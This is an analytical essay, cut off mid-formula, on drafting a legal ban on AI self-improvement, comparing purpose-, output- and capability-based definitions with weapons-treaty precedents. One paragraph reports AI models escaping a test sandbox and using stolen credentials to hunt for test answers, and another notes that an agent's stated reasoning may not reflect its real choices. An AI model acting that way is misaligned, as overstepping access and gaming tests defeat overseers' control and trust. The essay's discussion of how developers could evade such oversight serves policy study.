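# Purpose-based, output-based and capability-based definitions of prohibited AI self-improvement

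## What a ban on AI self-improvement has to define

A ban on AI self-improvement is a proposed legal rule against using AI systems to develop more capable AI systems. Campaigners, lawmakers and the head of at least one leading AI company called for such limits during 2026, mostly in a sentence or two. Courts and inspectors would need a more detailed definition to enforce a ban. A purpose-based definition would forbid research that aims to make AI more capable, an output-based definition would forbid activity that does make it more capable, and a capability-based definition would forbid AI systems that are able to do such research. The choice determines what a regulator has to prove and how a developer might evade the rule.

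Companies train a modern AI model by running thousands of chips for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers until it performs well. Each large training run is part of a bigger research process, in which people propose a change to the method, write the code, test it on a small model, judge whether it helped, and use what worked in the next large run. Automated AI research means AI systems doing that work. Recursive self-improvement is the cycle that can follow, in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then do the same.

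People set the threshold for recursive self-improvement in different places. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that "we are not there yet". In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), applied the term to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and said this was starting to happen across the industry. A statute that banned "recursive self-improvement" without defining it would forbid something hypothetical under the June definition and current practice under the September one.

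Defining automated AI research raises the same problem. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked their interviewees about systems "able to meaningfully contribute" to building frontier models, the most advanced ones. They had deliberately loosened an older definition, which required a system that could replace any remote research worker at a leading company. By Anthropic's account, Claude met the looser definition by mid-2026 but not the stricter one.

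### How much of the research AI does now

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic concedes that line counts almost certainly overstate the productivity gain.

The models have improved most at running experiments toward a goal someone else has set. With each release, Anthropic gives the new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about 3 times the starting speed in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

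Anthropic also had a group of Claude agents work on their own on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers, working for about a week, had closed 23% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling on the scoring scale. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-size production models. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but choosing what was worth doing was still mostly human work, since people had picked the problem and written the scoring rule.

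A laboratory could automate most of its coding and still progress at the old rate if something else held it back. The research nonprofit METR investigated this at Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's findings that the company now improves its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and that AI assistance tentatively accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts those two figures into a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone.

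METR's estimate ranges widely, from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when models from other laboratories are included. Before METR published, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, pointed out that independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. It is hard to doubt that AI does a large share of the work at one leading laboratory, but much less certain how much this speeds up the field as a whole.

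### Why a limit on chips leaves a gap

A model's ability depends on how much computing power went into it and on how well the software used that power. Chips are the obvious thing to regulate because they are physical, expensive and countable, and a law that capped the computing power in a training run would not have to define research. But such a cap would limit only the amount of computing power and leave software improvements unrestricted.

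Suppose the law caps every training run at an amount of computation C, and researchers then find a method that needs half the computation for the same performance. A run at the cap now yields what the old method would have yielded at 2C. The factor of 2 is called the compute-equivalent gain, g, which is the multiple of computing power the old method would need to match the new one. A developer at the cap gets the equivalent of g × C, so research that raises g improves models even though the law fixes C. If g doubled every year (an invented rate), then after three years developers could fully comply and still train models that would once have needed eight times the legal limit.

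METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain Anthropic's acceleration, which suggests that this worry is more than theoretical. The 52-fold speed-up is also a software gain, but it is not a measure of g for a frontier model. A person can quadruple the speed of that code in a working day, so it started with plenty of room for improvement, and the code behind a real frontier run presumably has less.

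A cap does slow research somewhat, because experiments also run on chips. Compute came up as a possible limit on automated research in 11 of the 25 interviews that Field and colleagues held, and Anthropic describes large-scale research progress as mostly a function of tools and resources. A tight enough cap on all of a laboratory's computing would therefore slow g, but it would also restrict everything else the laboratory uses its chips for, including serving customers. A research ban targets g directly but requires someone to define research.

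### From an open letter to bills

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an internal test environment, reached the open internet, and used stolen credentials to enter the production systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, looking for the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta ...*).

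They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, arguing that competition keeps any single company or country from slowing alone and that the means of slowing together do not exist. They also did not define pacing. IFP called the term vague and proposed that policymakers specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks, set thresholds for them, and steer computing power and talent elsewhere once a developer crosses one. IFP did not say whether the list should be based on the speed of the research, the kind of capability it pursues, or something else.

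In September, Amodei argued that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. On 28 September the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on the risks of AI, responded to a joint statement by heads of state with one of its own, *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use ...* (Brakel, 2026). In it Brakel, the institute's policy director, called on countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement until research had made it safe, and credited the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, with the demand. Brakel also called for investment in hardware verification, so that a later agreement between the United States and China could be checked. The statement does not include a test for whether a company is using recursive self-improvement.

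Rep. George Whitesides introduced a bill to monitor self-improving systems in direct response to the employees' letter (*Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*). Other 2026 bills go further, some by combining definitions and some by limiting computing power. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported bills in both the United States and the United Kingdom. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) included "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" among five principles for federal-style frontier legislation. How much that principle would restrict depends heavily on what "full" means.

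AI researchers are divided over whether a fixed line would help. In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people from frontier companies, universities and elsewhere. Twenty placed the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Almost all favoured transparency measures, but they split over "red lines", limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments. The sample was not random (182 people received invitations), so the counts show that well-placed people disagree but are weak evidence of how divided the field is.

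Field and colleagues describe a "specification problem" in drafting a ban. The more precisely drafters define a threshold, for example as a score on a particular benchmark, the less well it captures the danger that prompted it. A vague threshold such as "autonomous self-improvement" captures the danger better but is very hard to measure. One interviewee at a frontier company expected verification to be "a nightmare". Another participant thought that thresholds set too early would handicap useful work and those set too late would be useless.

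### The parts of a prohibition

Lawyers break a prohibition into elements, and a drafter has to decide each one, including whom the rule binds. Field and colleagues quote a declaration from an international meeting of AI scientists in Beijing: "No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval." This is clear enough as a principle, but a law can't be addressed to the AI system, because no court can fine a model. The rule has to name a company, its directors, the individual researcher or perhaps the owner of the data centre.

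The definition must next specify the conduct, meaning what the person does, such as carrying out research, training a model or keeping one on a server. Many rules also require the prosecutor to prove a state of mind, known as the mental element. This may be purpose (the person wanted the outcome), knowledge, recklessness (running a risk one is aware of) or negligence (missing a risk one should have seen). In many legal systems, for example, a person who breaks into a house in order to steal commits burglary on entry, even if there is nothing worth taking. Other rules impose strict liability, which requires no particular state of mind. Under such a rule, a factory whose waste reaches a river has to pay whatever its managers intended.

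Because the river rule depends on a result, the regulator must show that this factory's waste caused the harm. Anthropic already has an internal rule with the same structure. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company's safety policy sets a threshold with two conditions: capabilities progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation, rather than more computing power, is a plausible cause. In early November 2026 the company stated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, after reading METR's report, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it. Informed readers thus disagreed about whether a single company had met its own test.

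Circumstances are the facts that must hold for the conduct to be unlawful, such as the absence of a licence or the size of the model. The burden of proof determines who must prove all this and how firmly. Criminal courts commonly require proof beyond reasonable doubt, civil courts require something closer to more likely than not, and a statute can shift part of the burden onto the developer. Shifting the burden matters here because the developer holds nearly all the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was based on unusually deep access, but Anthropic still redacted most of the evidence that the assessors had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. A regulator would need the power to compel such material and a way to use it in a hearing without revealing it to competitors.

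The same wording also has different effects in a treaty, which binds states, and in a criminal statute, which binds companies and people. A state that has promised to prevent certain research breaches the treaty if it does the research itself or fails to stop it, and its officials' intent generally does not matter unless the treaty makes it relevant. Other states look for breaches through inspections and intelligence, and usually respond with diplomatic pressure or sanctions. Under a criminal statute, offenders can lose money or liberty, so courts expect wording clear enough for researchers to know beforehand what is forbidden. A treaty can use looser wording if it sets up a body to interpret it, but each member state then has to turn that wording into domestic law that its own courts can apply.

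### Three model clauses

Stripped to one sentence each, the definitions look like this:

- Purpose-based: "No developer may carry out research with the aim of producing a capability gain."
- Output-based: "No developer may carry out activity that produces a capability gain."
- Capability-based: "No developer may make, hold or run a system that is able to do automated AI research."

A capability gain is a rise in what an AI system can do, or a fall in the computing power needed to reach the same performance. The definition includes the second kind of gain because a cap on chips does not prevent it.

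Under the purpose-based clause, the regulator must prove what the researchers were trying to do. A failed experiment is as much a breach as a successful one, just as a burglary can be complete before anything is stolen. Under the output-based clause, the regulator must measure the gain and trace it to the developer's act. The clause covers "activity" because a gain can come from work that nobody would call research, such as repairing a fault in a data pipeline. It mentions no state of mind and so points toward strict liability, although courts in some countries read a mental element into serious crimes whose definitions lack one.

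The capability-based clause depends on a fact about the system itself. The developer's plans do not matter, much as an owner's plans do not matter under a law against keeping an unlicensed firearm. The regulator has to show what the system can do, which requires testing it.

Only the capability-based clause mentions automation. Taken literally, the purpose-based and output-based clauses would also stop a person from working out a better training method without AI, which would amount to a ban on AI progress generally. To cover only self-improvement, a drafter can add the condition "by means of automated AI research", but must then say how much of the work AI has to do before the clause applies. A low threshold would cover almost every project at a company where AI writes four-fifths of the code, while a high one would give developers a reason to keep a human nominally in charge of each step.

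A draft treaty on superintelligence uses a fourth form, the expected-result definition, which would forbid research that a reasonable expert would expect to improve AI capabilities.

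## Banning research by its purpose

The main advantage of a purpose-based definition is that regulators can stop a project as soon as they learn of it, before any capability gain exists. The developer also can't use the idea's failure as a defense. Acting early matters because once people know a better training method, such as a code change that halves the computing power a model needs, a court can't make them forget it.

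Purpose can also matter under laws built on another definition, if they punish attempts. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, from Senator Sanders's office, lists penalties for anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the pauses and prohibitions in a 2026 US bill. They include up to 20 years in prison for a person and the "corporate death penalty" for a company. American courts generally require purpose for an attempt, even where carelessness is enough for the completed offence. A prosecutor who charged a failed effort under such a bill would probably have to show what the developers were trying to do.

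### How much mixed motive the wording tolerates

Researchers rarely have only one reason for a project. Suppose a team changes its training method so that a model makes fewer mistakes when it summarises medical records. The team wants safer summaries, and the sales department wants hospitals as customers. Everyone involved knows the change might also make the model better at science, and a few hope it will.

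A ban on research "intended to" produce a capability gain probably covers this project, since some of the team want that gain, among other things. Courts also tend to treat the means a person chooses as intended, along with the end. Without that rule, the ban would cover almost nothing a company does, because the company could always say that it wanted revenue and improved the model only to get it.

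If the clause covers only research "primarily designed to" produce a gain, someone has to decide which of a team's motives is the main one. A team that cares slightly more about helping hospitals than about advancing science would fall outside the ban, even if its research produced the same gain as a banned project. A developer with a respectable main reason for every project would never breach the clause.

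"Designed" is also ambiguous. In the *Model Penal Code*, a model criminal statute that American legal scholars wrote for legislatures to adopt, "designed" and "with intent" both mean "purposely". But in *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent*, Enemark argues that "designed" in the treaty on biological weapons refers to an object's engineering features, regardless of what its user intends. A rifle is designed to fire bullets even if someone intends to stir paint with it. Under this reading, whether a ban covered an AI experiment would depend on how the experiment was set up, including its scale and the tests used to score it. The set-up would be easier to prove than a motive, but the ban would also cover people who were not seeking a gain.

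"For the purpose of" can mean either "for the main purpose of" or "for a purpose of". Criminal courts often resolve real doubt about a law's meaning in favour of the accused, so a drafter who wants to cover research with mixed motives would do better to write "for purposes that include a capability gain".

Under the *Model Penal Code*, a purpose that depends on a condition still counts, unless the condition removes the harm the law is meant to prevent. A laboratory that develops a better training method, planning to use it only if a rival does so first, has the forbidden purpose. It has a better defence if it plans to use the method only after the government lifts the ban. A prosecutor could reply that the method's existence is itself the harm, since someone might steal it.

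### From purpose to recklessness

The *Model Penal Code* has four grades of mental state. The Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains that they were meant to replace words such as "maliciously" and "wickedly", which had no fixed meaning. A legislature that picks a lower grade makes the ban wider.

A team might train a model to check its own answers so that it makes fewer dangerous mistakes. The same training may also help the model solve harder problems, which would be a capability gain.

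| Mental state | What the prosecutor must show about the gain | When the self-checking project is a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing it was the team's conscious object | The team wanted the model to solve harder problems |
| Knowledge | The team was aware that it was practically certain | Earlier projects of this kind had nearly always produced a gain, and the team knew |
| Recklessness | The team consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it, a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would act | The team knew that, say, one such project in three produced a gain, and went ahead without a good enough reason |
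| Negligence | The team should have been aware of such a risk, and missing it was a gross deviation from reasonable care | Nobody thought about the risk, though any competent team would have |

"Practically certain" is a very high standard for research, because someone trying an untested idea can truthfully say they did not know it would work. Moving from purpose to knowledge therefore brings little more exploratory work under the ban. It brings in much more at the end of the process, when a team uses a method that has already worked on small models in a large training run.

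The ban covers exploratory work if recklessness is enough for a violation. But the risk also has to be "unjustifiable", so a judge or jury would have to weigh a project's safety benefit against the danger of a more capable model. That is a hard policy question, and leaving it to a jury in each case seems like a poor way to answer it. If negligence were enough, the clause would come close to the expected-result definition, since both depend on what a competent person would have foreseen.

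If a statute doesn't specify a grade of fault, the Code requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness. If it does specify one, that grade normally applies to every material element of the offence. So if the ban covers only research done "by means of automated AI research", and the specified grade is purpose, the prosecutor must also show that the accused was aware that AI was doing the work, or believed or hoped that it was. An executive who never asked how the experiments were run might then have a defence. The Code partly deals with this by treating a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists as knowing it, unless they actually believe otherwise.

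### Whose purpose counts

Inside a company, the researcher may want a publication, the manager a promotion and the board a better product. The *Model Penal Code* can treat a corporation as a "person", so a prosecutor can charge the company, but must still show its purpose through what someone in it intended.

American federal courts generally attribute an employee's intent to the company if the employee was doing their job and acting at least partly for the company's benefit. English courts traditionally required the intent to belong to someone senior enough to count as the company's directing mind. If a junior researcher slips a capability experiment into a safety project, the company would probably be guilty under the American approach and innocent under the traditional English one. If an executive wants the capability gain and assigns the work to people who think they are studying reliability,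 the company may be guilty under both approaches, though the people who ran the experiments have done nothing wrong.

Governments also have trouble verifying the purpose of each other's research. The US State Department's annual report on arms control compliance (2025) defines a state biological warfare programme as a "leadership-approved effort", so the definition depends on the leadership's purpose. An outside observer can often see what a laboratory is doing but not who approved it or why.

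When an AI agent chooses an experiment, there may be no human purpose behind it. For example, an engineer might tell a group of agents to reduce customer complaints about a coding assistant. Overnight, the agents work out that most complaints concern difficult problems, try forty changes to the training method, and keep one that makes the model much better at programming. The agents cannot commit the offence, because the Code defines an "act" as a bodily movement and a "person" as a human being or an organisation. The engineer lacked the prohibited purpose, because they wanted fewer complaints and did not know about the forty changes. This is a serious weakness, because a ban on self-improvement is mainly about the most automated research, where the purpose-based clause works worst.

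The human purpose behind AI research is usually still easy to identify. In Anthropic's experiment on supervising stronger models, for example, people wrote the scoring rule, and a scoring rule is good evidence of what someone wants. A developer that rewards its agents for higher marks in mathematics would struggle to deny an interest in mathematics. There will be less of this evidence if agents start setting their own problems and scoring rules.

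A statute could treat every goal an agent adopts as the purpose of whoever launched it. This rule is simple, but it comes close to strict liability, because engineers would be liable for goals they would have vetoed. It would be fairer to require only recklessness rather than purpose. An engineer would then be in breach for giving agents access to the training code while ignoring a known risk that the agents would use it for prohibited research.

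The legislature could also impose a duty to review any change that agents make to a training method. It would have to write this duty into law, because under the Code a failure to act is an offence only if the law expressly makes it one or imposes a duty to act. This looks like the most workable fix, because an inspector can check whether a review took place without working out what anyone wanted.

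### What a regulator would look at

Research proposals are the obvious place to look for evidence of purpose. Before a ban exists, they tend to be frank about expected gains, because someone asking for chips and staff has to explain what the company will get in return. But proposals are also the easiest evidence to sanitize. Once people know that a regulator will read their proposals, they will write them with that in mind.

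Records of computing power are harder to fake than a stated purpose, because chips that are busy with one job can't do another. Suppose a company describes a project as a study of how models refuse dangerous requests, but gives it enough chips to train a full-size model and scores every run on mathematics and programming. Neither the number of chips nor the choice of tests fits the description. Such mismatches would be easier to spot if developers reported how they divided all their computing power between safety and capability work. A large allocation still proves little on its own, because safety methods that work on small models can fail on full-size ones, which gives an honest safety team a good reason to ask for large runs.

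Internal messages can show what people thought at the time. A message such as "nobody will object if we call it robustness" would nearly settle a case. Most messages are less helpful because they contain jokes, boasts and half-formed hopes. A search through the messages of several thousand employees will almost always find somebody who was excited about a more capable model, and the regulator would then have to show that this excitement was the reason for the project.

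Staff can testify about what the official labels meant in practice and which results their managers rewarded. Testimony may be the only way to uncover an aim that nobody wrote down. But witnesses risk their careers by talking, some have grudges, and each may know only a small part of the project.

Agents can leave a fuller record than people do, since a developer can log every instruction and experiment. An agent's written explanation of why it did something is less reliable than the logs of what it did, because a model's stated reasoning does not always match what produced its choice.

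### The chemical weapons test

Arms control negotiators have dealt with this problem for decades, because a factory can turn the same chemical into a pesticide or a weapon. Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention contains a rule lawyers call the general purpose criterion. Toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them count as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and the exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement.

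A toxic chemical is a weapon unless its holder has a permitted purpose for it. The model clause on AI starts from the opposite presumption, so research is lawful until the regulator proves that its purpose is forbidden.

The test of types and quantities checks a claimed purpose against what inspectors can identify and weigh. A state that says it is testing gas masks could justify holding a few grams of nerve agent, but not several tonnes. The treaty also does not treat a plant as a weapons factory for unavoidably making one of the most tightly controlled chemicals as a by-product, provided that the chemical is at most 3% of the total product and the plant is subject to declaration and inspection.

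The treaty's supporting lists, called Schedules, identify chemicals for verification and direct inspectors to where violations are most likely. The ban covers any chemical, listed or not, whose action on life processes can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm. A newly invented nerve agent that is on no list is therefore a weapon from the start, unless it has a permitted purpose.

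An AI statute could copy most of this, including a broad ban, a set of permitted purposes, and a list of activities that developers must report, such as large training runs or giving agents access to training code. Limits on quantity would be harder to copy. A gram of nerve agent is enough to test a mask but far too little to fight a war, whereas a small experiment that discovers a better training method yields the entire method, which the company can then use in as many runs as it likes. An inspector who finds that a project used very little computing power has therefore learned almost nothing about how dangerous its results are.

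Inspectors may learn more from the types of work done. They could look at which skills the researchers measured, what data they used, and above all whether the results went to the team that trains the next model. A safety project that regularly supplies improvements to that team is hard to call pure safety work, though a company would also want its safety methods in its next model.

Chemical inspectors have had some success with declared programmes, but less with undeclared ones. According to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*, China declared a small former weapons programme in 1997, and more than 500 OPCW inspections had verified its dismantling by 2024. Russia belongs to the same treaty and is subject to the same inspections, but the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* reports an American finding that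 it has kept a secret chemical weapons programme and used such weapons twice in recent years.

### A purpose rule without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972 and in force since 1975, has a similar definition and no inspectorate. Article I bans biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventive, protective or other peaceful purposes. It separately bans weapons, equipment and delivery devices "designed" to use those agents for hostile purposes or in war.

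The negotiators deliberately kept the definition broad. NTI (2025), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes this as an attempt to future-proof the treaty against biology's dual uses, which early genetic engineering had already made apparent. Bijl, Cürük and Ding conclude in *The INTENT Framework* (2025) that the intent-based definition is still resilient and can adapt to new technology. That adaptability is attractive for AI, where a statute that named the training methods of 2026 could be out of date within a year.

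The Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1972 and violated it on an enormous scale. *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999) recounts that Soviet leaders set up an organisation called Biopreparat in 1973 and 1974 to hide weapons work behind civilian biotechnology. At its height, Biopreparat had 52 sites and probably at least 50,000 employees, and real civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any site. Across the civilian and military parts of the programme, at least nine sites could each produce hundreds of tons of agent. The programme was plainly illegal under Article I, and a better definition would not have made the violation any clearer.

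Other governments lacked proof. Davis stresses that Western officials were not looking very hard, and one senior British official still called the biological threat "nebulous" in 1979, despite a release of anthrax at Sverdlovsk. The breakthrough came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected. British and American experts first visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991, and a second senior defector, Kanadjan Alibekov, followed in 1992. It took about 15 years and the help of defectors to establish the purpose of a programme with tens of thousands of staff. The purpose of a research project at an AI company might be even harder to establish, since the project might involve only a dozen people.

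Iraq also used civilian cover. According to Davis, its weapons programme began in an ostensibly civilian trade organisation and took equipment from places such as vaccine plants. United Nations inspectors had far more access there than anyone had in the Soviet Union, yet in 1999 they still had no confidence that Iraq had given the programme up. After the 2003 invasion, American-led teams searched the country and found no stocks of biological weapons. A purpose test can therefore also fail in the other direction, because a country can remain under suspicion long after its weapons are gone.

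Bans based on purpose are especially hard to verify in biology. The EU Non-Proliferation and DisarmamentConsortium, a network of research institutes, points out that few parts of a biological weapons programme are both unique to offensive work and easy for outsiders to detect, whereas nuclear programmes leave distinctive traces. AI research is similar to biology in this way. Analysts can use satellite images to find a large data centre and estimate how much power it uses, but not to determine whether its chips are being used to run safety tests or to develop a better training method.

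The State Department's report shows how governments judge purpose when they can't inspect. It finds Russia and North Korea in violation of the treaty, but expresses only "concerns" about China and Iran. Its evidence on Russia includes the Soviet history, costly renovations at a military institute that once turned viruses into weapons, and yearly declarations of "nothing new to declare". The department admits that it still has difficulty telling some permitted health and defence research in Iran from prohibited work. It suspects that Iran is keeping research in a state that would let its leaders switch to weapons on demand, but does not know whether they have ordered the switch. If they have not, the same experiments might be legal.

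Russia has also accused others, calling a formal meeting of the treaty's members in 2022 over alleged violations by Ukraine and the United States. The meeting ended without agreement on whether the allegations had merit, according to Arms Control Law's *Russia's apoplexy over biological research* (2022). The Russian International Affairs Council's *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind* reports that a Russian diplomat accused Germany in May 2026 of running a military biological programme in Ukraine, and argues that without verification the treaty is gradually becoming an arena for political accusations. The council is a Russian think tank and hardly neutral about the German case, but the UN Secretary-General also complained in December 2026 that the treaty still provides no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced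 biological weapons* (2026).

### When defensive research looks offensive

Governments also struggle to apply a purpose test to their own research. Scientists building defences against a pathogen need to know how it infects people, resists drugs and survives in the air, and so do weapons developers. Enemark examines three secret American projects, all officially defensive, that the *New York Times* revealed in September 2001.

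In Project Clear Vision, contractors built and tested copies of a small Soviet bomb designed to spread bacteria, filling them with harmless substitutes. Some government lawyers thought this was legal as long as nobody meant to use the bombs offensively. Other officials replied that "a bomb was a bomb was a bomb". Enemark sides with them, because Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention makes an exception for peaceful purposes for biological agents but not for delivery devices. James Leonard, who had led the American negotiators, also said that the treaty was never meant to allow such devices for defence.

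Project Bacchus tested whether a terrorist could build an anthrax plant from commercially available parts without anyone noticing. It produced two pounds of harmless bacteria, but Enemark considers it questionable at best because the equipment could have made anthrax. Project Jefferson aimed to reproduce, in amounts of a gram or less, a vaccine-resistant strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had described in published work. Enemark thinks this was probably the most defensible of the three projects because the threat already existed and the quantity was tiny, though some doubt remains about its purpose.

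The US statute on biological weapons is looser than the treaty because it exempts delivery systems for protective and other peaceful purposes, which may be why officials considered Clear Vision legitimate. An international ban on AI research could weaken in the same way if each country writes its own list of permitted purposes.

Ideas of what counted as defence also changed. In 1989 the head of the US Army's infectious disease institute told the Senate that the treaty prohibited research to make microbes more virulent or easier to spread. By 2004 a new federal biodefence centre was planning work that its deputy director summarised as "Acquire, Grow, Modify, Store, Stabilize, Package, Disperse". Tucker, in *Biological Threat Assessment*, puts civilian biodefence spending at $414 million at the time of the 2001 attacks and the request for 2005 at about $7.6 billion. Enemark notes that the State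 Department was meanwhile citing Chinese papers on the stability of airborne bacteria as possible evidence of a weapons programme.

AI safety researchers are in a similar position when they train a model to deceive people so that they can learn to detect deception, or test the limits of a model's abilities to find out how dangerous it is. Their purpose may be entirely protective, but the work looks much like capability research, and a rival company or foreign government would have to decide whether to believe what the researchers say about it.

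### Relabelling and other evasions

The easiest way to evade a purpose-based ban is to give capability work another name. "Efficiency" is a poor choice if the statute counts a fall in required computing power as a capability gain, because a team that says it wants training to use less computing power has then admitted the prohibited purpose. "Product improvement" is a safer label, because a company can say it wants its coding assistant to satisfy more customers without mentioning that customers are satisfied when the assistant solves harder problems. If the clause treats a chosen means as intended, a prosecutor can rebut that defence, but still has to prove that the company chose a capability gain as the means.

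Safety is the most useful label for getting research past a purpose-based ban, because much safety work also makes models more capable. A reliable way for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one would make the stronger one safer, but it could also help a developer train models on problems that are too hard for people to mark.

A developer could evade a purpose-based ban without lying. Suppose it has ten safety projects of roughly equal merit and funds the three with the largest side benefits for capability. Every team then has an honest safety purpose, and every proposal is accurate. The forbidden purpose exists only in the choice among projects, which one executive may have made alone and never explained. A regulator could look for a pattern over several years, but proving a single case seems very hard.

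Researchers can also evade a ban by not writing down their aims. Their proposal might just be to "examine the effect of data ordering on training", while they discuss the result they hope for only in person. Legislators can respond by requiring researchers to file a statement of purpose before any experiment above a certain size. Failing to file one is then a breach in itself, and a false statement may be easier to prove than the underlying offence. But researchers often don't know what they are looking for until they find it, so honest statements will be vague too.

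Companies can also divide knowledge of a project among their employees. One group might prepare the data, another adjust the training code and a third run the tests, while only two or three executives know how the parts fit together. Some American courts have let prosecutors add up what different employees knew and attribute the total to the company. Prosecutors would find it much harder to prove a purpose this way, because several innocent aims do not add up to a guilty one. The rule that awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge helps prosecutors against executives who avoid asking, but only if the offence requires no more than knowledge. A regulator also can't treat divided knowledge as suspicious in itself, since AI companies have good reasons to keep their methods from thieves and competitors.

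### Inferring purpose from conduct

Courts routinely infer purpose from behaviour. If someone brought a crowbar to a stranger's back door at night, a jury would probably infer that they intended to break in. A regulator could similarly argue that a "safety" project had another purpose if it measured only programming skill, used more computing power than its stated question needed, and sent its results straight to the team that trains the next model.

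A statute could go further by listing signs of a forbidden purpose and presuming that purpose in any project that shows them. The developer would then have to use its own records to prove a permitted purpose. The rarer forbidden projects are, the larger the share of honest teams among those that must defend themselves. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 projects out of 1,000 have a forbidden aim, and that the signs appear in 80% of those and in 10% of the honest ones. The presumption then applies to 40 forbidden projects and 95 honest ones, so about 70% of the teams that must defend themselves have done nothing wrong. Large companies can afford lawyers and detailed records, but a university group may drop the topic instead.

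In American criminal cases, the Constitution generally prevents a statute from making the accused disprove an element of the offence, although jurors may still infer purpose from conduct. Rules that presume a banned purpose unless the researcher disproves it therefore fit better in licensing and civil penalties. Legislatures have more freedom to make the accused prove a defence, so a drafter could also follow the Chemical Weapons Convention by banning a broad category of experiments and making a permitted purpose a defence. But every honest team running those experiments would then need the defence. Rules on gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous, avoid much of this argument about motive because they depend on the result experts expect.

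Another approach is to establish the purpose of the work before it begins. *Ensuring Compliance With the Biological Weapons Convention* (2009), from CISSM, a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, describes how five governments checked that their own biodefence work was defensive. In Canada, three outside experts audited the whole programme, including its classified parts, every year and could talk to research staff privately and off site. The US Department of Homeland Security reviewed all its projects, generally required approval before they started, and kept an archive of its decisions. The Department of Defense, whose biodefence budget was almost seven times as large, let projects begin unless someone stopped them.

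These were governments reviewing themselves, so the arrangements provide little evidence of how well they would catch someone determined to cheat. They could still protect honest researchers from prosecution. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person who reasonably relies on an official grant of permission has a defence even if the permission later turns out to be wrong. A safety team that had described its project truthfully and received written approval would therefore know in advance that it was safe from prosecution.

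Approval takes time, though, and reviewers have reason to be cautious, since people will blame them for allowing a dangerous project but seldom for refusing a useful one. According to CISSM, the German military was unlikely to fund research with considerable potential for abuse. Similar caution at an AI regulator would mostly affect research on controlling very capable models, because that work tends to look the most like an attempt to build them.

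## Banning activity that produces capability gains

An output-based definition prohibits activity that produces capability gains, whatever the researchers' reasons. A developer that wanted only safer summaries of medical records is in breach if its new training method also makes the model better at science. Enforcers don't have to search old messages for evidence of motive, and a developer can't avoid the ban by calling its capability work safety work.

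The regulator must instead prove that a capability gain occurred, that it was large enough to count, and that the developer's activity caused it. The model clause sets no minimum size, but any usable version would need one, because almost every change to a training run moves some score slightly.

"Activity" is also a broad word. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews ways of improving a model after its main training. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt requires no training, yet on one language benchmark it helped more than a 26-fold increase in training compute would have. A developer's employee who wrote such a prompt would therefore have produced a large capability gain. Limiting the clause to changes in the model or in how people train it would exclude prompting, but it would also exclude the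 software that lets a model work as an agent, which can produce large gains too.

### Benchmark scores and chance

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so the obvious test is to run the old and new models on the same benchmark and compare the scores. Part of any score is luck, however. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random sample of all the tasks someone might have set. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in a score, is then

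SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

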